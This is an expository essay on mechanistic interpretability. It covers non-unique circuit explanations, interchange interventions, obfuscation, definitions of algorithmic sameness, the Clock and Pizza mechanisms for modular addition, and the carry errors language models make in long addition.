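Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and the researchers counted 56 such formulas of limited depth.

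They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits first, by removing connections and neurons and checking whether the rest still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". With a threshold of 1.5, it computes "and". Neurons in later layers rule out some of these readings, because a neuron's reading must be consistent with those of the neurons that feed it. On average, about 536 readings per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

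In the other search, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables in every interchange intervention. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both matched, with a total of 159 different alignments.

Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce the number significantly further.

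This may be partly because XOR has only four possible inputs. Apart from the noise that the researchers added, a wrong algorithm could fail on only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Tasks with more possible inputs allow more tests. In five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point, He and colleagues found that exactly one pair of the 144 heads passed their test for the Mary-and-John task. But scale alone doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly.

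### When the map does the work

The alignments in those experiments used groups of whole neurons. If researchers may use any reversible map, the situation is worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interchange interventions can then align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. They make three further assumptions about the network and one about the inputs:

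- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- every layer has different activations for different inputs;
- in every layer, some activations lead to any desired output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

For example, we can "find" a carry in an adder that uses remainders. At the start, the device stores four remainders, two for each number. These can represent 40,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 199, but only 10,000 of those pairs are questions in our domain. The map translates the remainders of 57 and 68 into "carry 1, question 57 + 68". If we swap in a carry of 0, we get "carry 0, question 57 + 68". No real question produces this combination, so we can assign it to any unused state of the device. We choose the remainders of 115 and 0. The device adds those correctly and returns 115, as a column adder would after the same swap.

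For 58 + 67, which also has a carry and a sum of 125, we choose another unused state, such as the remainders of 114 and 1. Each answer needs at most 100 unused states and has at least 100 available, so we can complete the map for every question. The remainder adder then passes every interchange test for a carry, although it never computes one. All the information about carrying is in the map, which is in effect a large stored table.

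In practice, maps have to be learned from examples, so a proof that one exists might not matter. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible nonlinear maps on language models from the Pythia family, using a task like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appeared. The maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also had some success with the two smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task.

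### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a test of what the model does. But Sutter and colleagues admit that this doesn't show that networks store variables linearly, and other studies have found variables that networks store nonlinearly, which linear maps may miss.

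Another safeguard is to test the map on new examples, because a map that works only on its training examples is probably just a lookup table of answers. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

Linear maps can also mislead. In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations of the activations couldn't find one. A slightly more flexible linear map could, and interventions using it had the effects the carrying algorithm predicts. For example, copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them.

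They explain this by two unrelated directions in the model's activations. Activations differ along the first between sums with and without a carry, and moving them along the second changes the answer by 10. The map joined the two directions, so swapping the value along the first also changed the value along the second. Similarly, if an experimenter wired the indicator lamp on our remainder adder to a dial that shifts the answer by 10, the lamp would seem to control the tens digit, but only because of the added wire. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that, given two such directions, a linear map can produce one if the directions aren't parallel and the activations for each kind of sum lie close enough together along the first. The small loss of accuracy is strong evidence against this carry but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.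 The model might also compute a carry elsewhere.

### Different circuits, same computation

The Llama result came from testing both whether a feature can control the answer and whether the model needs that feature. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation should pass several different kinds of test, and that researchers should justify leaving out any part of the network. They doubt that simplicity can decide between rival explanations, since an explanation isn't wrong just because it has one more neuron than another.

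Several tests together can also show that apparently different explanations agree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The study used four sets of words, grouped from less to more common, and a fifth set that mixed them. A standard program searched for the connections that mattered for the task. Three runs for each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets produced 75 circuits.

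The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, three runs with words from the same band had only 21–27% of their connections in common. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare words by one method and common words by another. Further tests didn't support this:

- A circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.
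- Connections found for only one set of words improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In every model but the smallest, connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that separated a core common to all five from the full circuit.
- Also apart from the smallest model, activations copied between bands produced the source's answer at least 94% of the time, and copying within a band worked no better.

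These tests might be unable to detect different methods. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy from the text or look up the answer in a memorised list, depending on the first word. In six models, they confirmed by disabling components that the two rules used different parts. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had little in common, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The researchers would still have missed differences within single components or between positions in the text.

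This makes the large number of circuits found in the XOR networks less worrying, because some of them may be different routes for the same computation. It doesn't explain all of them, since some interpretations assign incompatible logic gates to the same neurons. Whether two circuits count as one algorithm also depends on how "algorithm" is defined, as with the "Clock" and "Pizza" circuits in networks trained on modular addition.

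### Claiming less

Researchers can also avoid the problem by making weaker claims. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees only that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. The method repeatedly deletes a random selection of the examples and searches for the circuit again. It keeps a component that is present in more than a proportion τ of the searches, excludes one that is absent from more than τ, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples,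 where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down, and p is the probability of deleting each example. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The resulting circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. A stable circuit could still be one of several that would work, and the guarantee doesn't cover what its components compute.

The claims that He and colleagues tested are weak in a similar way. An investigator who shows that some pair of heads is enough has learned something definite about a model's internals, even if she can't identify its algorithm.

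### Programs that hide where they came from

So far, better access to the device has always helped reveal its algorithm. Cryptographers have found a limit to what access can reveal, even to someone who has the complete code and can run it, record its execution and change it.

It's easy to write code that hides which of the four adders it came from. We run one adder on all 10,000 pairs and hand over only the table of results, which is the same for all four. This isn't feasible for numbers of, say, 40 digits, because the table would need 10⁸⁰ entries. Indistinguishability obfuscation achieves something similar without listing every answer.

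Boaz Barak and colleagues defined it in 2001. An obfuscator O is an efficient program, which may make random choices, that rewrites other programs. For this purpose, a program is a network of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. O is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

1. O(P) gives the same output as P for every input.
2. O(P) is larger than P by at most a polynomial factor.
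3. If P and Q have the same size and the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell O(P) from O(Q). For every efficient test T, the difference between the probability that T answers "yes" to O(P) and the probability that it answers "yes" to O(Q) is negligible.

The user of O can increase a security setting, λ. "Negligible" means that as λ grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and 1 over every higher power of λ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of λ.

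Suppose someone builds two networks of gates that add 40-digit numbers, one by column addition and the other by remainders, pads the smaller one to the same size, and obfuscates one of them. The investigator receives the obfuscated network and may also have both originals. Any recording or interchange intervention she can carry out on the code in a reasonable time counts as an efficient test, as does any probe she can train. By the third condition, no such test gives her more than a negligible advantage over guessing which adder the obfuscated network came from.

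Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. The protection depends on the observer having limited computing time. With unlimited time, she could run the obfuscator on both original programs with every possible random choice and look for the code she was given.

The investigator can still follow every step that the obfuscated program takes. The code fully specifies how the program adds, though probably not in a form she would recognise as columns or remainders. But she can't feasibly find out which adder its author started with. Ordinary training doesn't include an obfuscation step, so the result is no reason to think that the procedures in trained networks are equally well hidden.

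## When two mechanisms count as the same algorithm: the case of modular addition

Even with a record of every intermediate state, the investigator can't say which algorithm a device uses until she has decided when two devices use the same one. Her standard must be stricter than equal outputs, by which all four adders would share one algorithm, but looser than identical program text, by which renaming a variable would create a new algorithm. Logicians disagree about whether any exact rule would work.

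### Two versions of Euclid

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two numbers. The usual modern version takes remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, which goes from (48, 18) to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6).

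Most mathematicians would call both the subtraction version and the division version the Euclidean algorithm. Yet the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who can't divide can still do it. Whether the two versions differ also depends on the machine. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

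A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, so this version goes straight to 6 without passing through 12. For some inputs, all its intermediate states differ from those of the ordinary version, but people also call it Euclid's algorithm. If they are right, the everyday notion of the same algorithm is looser than Buller's strong equivalence, which requires intermediate states to match.

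Their other main objection is that sameness may not be transitive. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, an equivalence relation requires A to be the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into piles of three to five, sorting each pile by insertion (putting each paper in its place among those already sorted) and merging the piles in pairs. This method is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort if there is only one pile. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough of these small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

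We can build a similar chain between two of the adders. A column adder for 60-digit numbers can look up the sum of each pair of digits in a small table. It would still add in columns if each column were two digits wide and the table were larger. If we keep widening the columns, we end up with a single 60-digit column and a table of every possible sum, which is the stored table.

### Proposals for a definition

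Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a class of essentially identical programs and accepts that the choice of classes is subjective. He counts two programs as the same algorithm if, for example, they differ only in the order of two unrelated tasks, or in whether they use one loop for both tasks or two. Others could draw the classes more finely or more coarsely, from one algorithm per program to one algorithm per function. Yanofsky's *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) studies the possible structures between those extremes.

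A more cautious approach is to set limits on what counts as the same algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines two relations for a restricted class of programs. It proposes the first as one acceptable standard of sameness. The second is a minimum requirement, so two programs that fail it would count as different algorithms under any acceptable standard. An investigator could then sometimes show that two algorithms differ without a complete definition of sameness.

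In *Elementary recursive algorithms*, the logician Yiannis Moschovakis (2021) defines an algorithm as a system of equations that define functions in terms of themselves and of specified basic operations, called primitives. The equation for mergesort says roughly that sorting a list means sorting each half and merging the results. How a machine solves the equations is a matter of implementation. Many step-by-step programs carry out mergesort, and Moschovakis doubts that any one of them deserves to be called the algorithm. On this view, the two versions of Euclid's algorithm have different primitives, division and subtraction, which is a reason to count them as two algorithms.

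Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, also starts from the two versions of Euclid's algorithm but replaces equivalence with a one-way relation, "implements". A program that repeatedly subtracts also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder, but a program that finds remainders by some other method doesn't implement the subtraction version. One program can therefore implement several algorithms, some more specific than others.

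Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich think that any useful standard will depend on a purpose. Suppose one program needs the output of another as its input. It could store the whole output, or save memory by running the other program again whenever it needs the next character. Someone programming a small device would treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time might call the difference a detail. Identification still isn't arbitrary, because whether a device stores the whole output is a matter of fact once the investigator has chosen a purpose and a set of basic operations. She has to state her standard, as she has to state the domain when she claims that two procedures are equivalent.

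### Numbers on a circle

Neural networks trained on modular addition are a good test of these ideas because researchers who have examined them closely disagree about whether the networks use one algorithm or two. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1 and adds them modulo p, where p is usually prime. With p = 59, there are 3,481 possible input pairs, and the networks in the dispute add all or nearly all of them correctly.

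The network represents each number by an embedding, a list of values that it learns during training. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition have repeatedly found that these embeddings form circles. The number t is at the point

(cos(wt), sin(wt)), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. When k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order, like the hours on a clock. When k = 2, each step from one number to the next goes twice as far round. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

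### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer uses these circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock because it adds angles, as we do when we work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. It finds the point for a + b by multiplying the coordinates of the two embeddings:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

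sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on how close c's point is to this one:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)).

Attention layers can multiply because they average values computed from the input, using weights that also depend on the input. To see what a transformer would do without this ability, Zhong and colleagues trained one whose attention always gave both inputs the same weight. It learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

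The Pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings. By a standard trigonometric identity, the midpoint between them is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor points at half the angle we want, and the first stretches, shrinks or reverses it. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer corresponds to the two opposite slices of the disc around its line, which explains the name.

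To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network has to double it. It doesn't matter whether the first factor has reversed the direction, because doubling turns a difference of 180° into a full turn. Absolute values can do the doubling approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ρ(x) + ρ(−x). The resulting scores are

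Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons in a trained network do the doubling. Each neuron in effect contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the network they studied most closely, the estimate was off by only 3–5%.

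### A worked example: 1 + 5 modulo 7

With p = 7 and k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4°. The number 1 is at (0.623, 0.782) and 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975).

The Clock's two formulas give (0.623, −0.782). This is the point at 308.6°, six steps round the circle, so the answer is 6.

The Pizza finds the midpoint, which is (0.200, −0.097). It lies close to the centre, in the direction −25.7°. Doubling gives −51.4°, which is the same direction as 308.6°. A simple version using absolute values computes

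|0.200| − |−0.097| ≈ 0.104

(|0.200 − 0.097| − |0.200 + 0.097|)/√2 ≈ −0.137

and so gets the point (0.104, −0.137), whose direction is about −53°. The nearest of the seven numbers is again 6.

Here are the scores from the exact formulas for two questions whose answer is 6:

| Candidate | Clock, either question | Pizza, 3 + 3 | Pizza, 1 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
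| 1 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

The Pizza's scores for 1 + 5 are 0.22 times the Clock's because of the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor doesn't depend on c, so it scales every candidate's score equally and can't change their order unless it is 0. That would require a and b to be exactly opposite each other on the circle, which is impossible when p is odd. The remaining factor, cos(w(a + b − c)), reaches its maximum of 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, c must then be the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The two algorithms are therefore extensionally equivalent if the record contains only the chosen answer, but not if it also includes the logits.

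By Buller's standard, the Clock and the Pizza aren't strongly equivalent either. The Clock combines two inputs modulo 7 into one of 7 points, one for each sum. The Pizza combines them into one of 28 midpoints, because it also keeps information about the difference between the inputs.

### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify trained networks automatically. One, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among questions with the same difference a − b, divided by the standard deviation of those logits among all questions. In an ideal Pizza, the correct answer's logit depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and a network with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

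The measure is undefined for an ideal Clock, because all its correct answers have the same logit and the calculation would be 0 divided by 0. The high value comes from imperfections in the trained network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network's embeddings, the correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suggested that the final scoring step was imprecise.

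The other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a candidate's logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The Pizza uses only their average, so a small change to either has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the network multiplies them. The average similarity was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other network. But constant attention makes a high value almost inevitable, so the logits are better evidence for the Pizza.

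Keeping a single circle also showed the effect of the extra factor. The constant-attention network then got only 32.8% of questions right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the trained networks tended to change from Pizzas to Clocks, and the change was fairly sharp. But only about 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings. The others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, so many networks may use neither algorithm.

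### A Pizza with the logits of a Clock

Yip and colleagues found that logits can also mislead. They studied networks with constant attention, which should be Pizzas, and compared one network's logits with both formulas. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, so anyone relying on that comparison would have called the network a Clock.

They then used the identity ρ(x) = (x + |x|)/2 to split each neuron's contribution into a linear part and an absolute-value part. For the absolute-value part alone, the result reversed, with 99% for the Pizza formula and 85% for the Clock. The network did carry out the Pizza algorithm, but something else changed its logits.

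The cause was a weaker signal at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a positive multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

to each score. This raises the correct answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weakest, and lowers it when they are close together. We can see the effect on the four kinds of question modulo 7 whose answer is 6, if we suppose that the network adds 0.4 times this term:

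| Question | Pizza factor | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 + 6 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 + 4 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1 + 5 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The factors on the right are almost equal, as they would be in a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same extra signal but thought it had little effect on the predictions, since the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a signal that rarely changes which answer scores highest can still change the pattern of the scores.

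Even without this signal, the two formulas are hard to tell apart by fit alone. They differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so each explains about 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same figure with synthetic data and therefore used further tests. Its networks, trained with several learning rules, had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding terms for the Pizza improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for a synthetic Pizza. This is good evidence that the networks' logits don't have the Pizza's pattern, but Yip and colleagues' result explains why it can't show how the networks computed them.

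### One template for both algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas follow one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainder adder in effect intersects two groups of numbers, one for each remainder. A prime modulus has no factors to define such groups, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use groups of neighbours on a circle instead.

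For example, when the answer is 6 modulo 7, its nearest neighbours are 5 and 0 on the circle with k = 1, and 2 and 3 on the circle with k = 2. If one set of neurons boosts the outputs for 5, 6 and 0 and another boosts those for 2, 6 and 3, only 6 is boosted by both. McCracken and colleagues call these groups of numbers approximate cosets, after the mathematical name for groups of numbers with the same remainder.

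They also proved that the number of circles a network needs to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 59, their formula implies that five circles with randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer, which scores 5, beats every other candidate by more than 0.5.

The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. For many training settings, replacing the neurons' values with fitted waves left the network's accuracy at 100%. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

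This doesn't directly contradict Zhong and colleagues, because the two groups use "algorithm" differently. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features in their template. Zhong and colleagues used it for what happens on each circle. In Seiller's terms, both kinds of network could implement the template without either implementing the other. McCracken and colleagues place their common solution at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system computes, while the difference between multiplying and averaging belongs at his second, algorithmic level.

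Fitting the template requires more than adding correctly, since a stored table has the same outputs but no groups of neighbours. The template is still quite permissive, because McCracken and colleagues' proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets applies to any neuron with a wave-like input. Most of the evidence for the template is therefore the experimental finding that the neurons' inputs are wave-like.

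### Do the Clock networks really multiply?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues raised a stronger challenge in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). They argue that networks with ordinary attention also mostly average the embeddings, and that the supposed Clock networks therefore use the Pizza algorithm.

They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. Each wave has a phase, which determines where it peaks. If the two phases are equal, the neuron's input is

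cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb))cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))sin φ.

The right side depends on the embeddings only through their sum, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. The inputs to all neurons of one frequency then form a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs depend on all four coordinates of the two embeddings and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these are the only two possibilities, so the Clock's circle, where all questions with the same sum share a point, can't occur.

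Their most direct evidence comes from the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a group of neurons with the same frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those two dimensions, the inputs formed the same kind of disc in both networks. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, a pattern that had seemed typical of the Pizza.

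They then trained hundreds of networks and compared the phases. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were very similar, with a distance of 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. A network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side formed a torus, and its distribution was 0.17 to 0.21 from each of the other two.

A topological comparison gave the same division. Betti numbers count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Networks with either kind of attention usually had a disc in the first layer and a disc or circle later. This alone is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, because many different calculations can produce a disc. The formula for each question's position on the disc is much more informative.

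The network that formed a torus also casts doubt on Zhong and colleagues' measures. Like a Clock, it had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, but it has no attention layer to multiply the embeddings. Such scores can rule out an ordinary Pizza without showing that the network multiplies.

Some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own results fit less well with the claim that the two kinds of attention produce the same algorithm. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two groups of networks fairly well, with a distance of 0.78, though some individual networks overlapped. With ordinary attention, some neurons received a second, smaller wave that depended directly on a + b, as in the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak non-linearity. It could also mean that these networks mostly average but do a little multiplication.

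They also propose more broadly that all the networks they studied, including the one with the torus, carry out the same map from pairs of points to a circle through different intermediate steps. Any network that represents its inputs and answer on circles and adds correctly has to carry out that map, so sharing it is close to computing the same function. Different intermediate steps are usually what people mean by different algorithms. The case for a single algorithm is much stronger for the two kinds of attention, where the intermediate steps look alike.

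### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides accept that these networks place numbers on circles, that several frequencies work together, and that the final scores are largest where cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest. They also agree that constant attention leads to averaging. Whether the ideal Clock and the ideal Pizza are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the level of description, and the answer can vary with the purpose. McCracken and colleagues' template is useful to researchers who hope to apply what they learn about one network to others trained on the same task, even if it ignores how each circle works. Someone who wants to predict which questions a damaged network will get wrong needs to know whether it averages, because averaging is least reliable for numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle.

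Whether networks with ordinary attention get their answers by multiplying is a factual question that no definition can settle. The disc in the published Clock network is strong evidence that averaging accounts for most of the variation in the neurons' inputs, but a small component can have a large effect on the output. McCracken and colleagues successfully replaced neurons with fitted waves, which also suggests averaging. However, they judged the replacements by accuracy, which can stay high in a network with several circles because one circle can make up for errors in another.

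An interchange intervention could test this more directly. Researchers would keep a single circle, split each neuron's input into the part that comes from adding the embeddings and the part that depends directly on a + b, and then replace one part at a time with the same part from another question. Suppose the network is computing 3 + 3 modulo 7 and the replacement comes from 1 + 4. If the network relies on averaging, replacing the first part should change its answer from 6 to 5, and replacing the second should have little effect. If it relies on multiplication, the results should be the other way round. Mixed inputs like these don't occur in normal use, so researchers should also remove each part in turn and record how the logits change on ordinary questions.

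The test should also include the networks with the lowest gradient symmetricity, because an average over hundreds of networks could hide a few that multiply. If some of them rely on multiplication, Zhong and colleagues were right that training can produce both mechanisms, although their measures may have put too many networks in the Clock group. If none do, these networks don't use the Clock, even though it is a correct way to add modulo a prime. McCracken and colleagues' template is compatible with either result.

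## What outputs and internals show about addition in language models

The networks trained on modular addition answer a fixed set of questions, each with a single token. A language model can receive sums of any length, and it often writes the answer in several tokens, starting from the left, whereas column addition starts from the right. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units carry. The units add up to 12, so they carry a 1, which brings the tens to 10 and makes the answer 402. A model that writes one digit at a time has to work out or guess the effect of that carry before it writes the 4.

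### Mistakes in long sums

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models add long numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model for only the sum. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. The Gemini version usually did the sum with a short Python script. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates may not hold for newer ones. The kinds of mistake the models made are more useful for identifying an algorithm than how often they failed.

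Two kinds of error were common. In a misalignment error, the answer begins as it would if one of the numbers had been shifted one or more places. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer beginning 567900 counts as misaligned. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places and required the first six digits to match, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time.

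In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is either one too low and the column to its right totals exactly 10, or one too high and that column totals exactly 9. These totals include any carry into the column. For example, writing 302 for 147 + 255 is a close-carry error because the tens total 10, but writing 115 for 57 + 68 is not, because the units total 15.

Bie and colleagues found that the two kinds of error together account for most of each model's mistakes. The share was about 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% for Claude Opus 4.1, 78% for GPT-4o, 63% for GPT-5, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

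Misalignment seems to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so the last group has only one or two digits unless the number's length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 appear to use similar tokens, and their misalignment rates also rose and fell with a period of three as numbers got longer. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, did not show this pattern. Longer tokens may still help on balance, since the models with one-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall.

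These errors are good evidence about how a model represents the numbers but poor evidence about how it adds them, because a shifted number leads to the same wrong sum by any method. A single misreading probably doesn't fully explain the errors, though, since the models tended to make further mistakes as they went on, which is why Bie and colleagues checked only six digits.

Close-carry errors are more useful, because they happen during the addition. Bie and colleagues proposed that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, so it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 15, that is about 46%. They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, by counting how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to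 the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula implies. A model that followed a consistently wrong rule, such as never carrying, would fail much earlier. The errors therefore look like occasional slips in a procedure that usually works, but many different procedures could produce this pattern.

### Which methods would make close-carry errors?

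The models' errors were concentrated in columns that totalled 9 or 10, and the wrong digits were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Occasionally omitting a carry doesn't explain this pattern. A model that added in columns and sometimes omitted a carry should do so as often when a column totals 15 as when it totals 10, and its digits should never be too high.

A model could also combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit. For 57 + 68, it might find that the answer ends in 5, estimate the sum at about 122, and choose the nearest number that ends in 5. This gives 125 as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. A worse estimate gives 115 or 135. Losing a carry also gives 115, so that answer alone would not show which method the model used. But the estimating model should fail about as often on 52 + 34, which has no carry, as on 57 + 68, and it has no special difficulty with digits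 that total 9 or 10.

Suppose the model adds the digits in each column exactly and estimates only what the columns further right contribute. In 147 + 255, the last two columns contribute 47 + 55 = 102, or 1.02 hundreds. This rounds down to a carry of 1, but an estimate of 0.98 would round down to 0. A small error wouldn't matter if the true contribution were 1.5 hundreds. It matters when the contribution is just below or just above 1, which happens exactly when the digits in the next column to the right total 9 or 10.

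Finally, the model could look at the next column alone and guess the carry whenever its digits add up to 9. The four methods go wrong in different places:

| Method | Where it fails | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition with forgotten carries | Any column that should produce a carry | Too low |
| Estimate of the whole sum, exact last digit | Any sum | Either |
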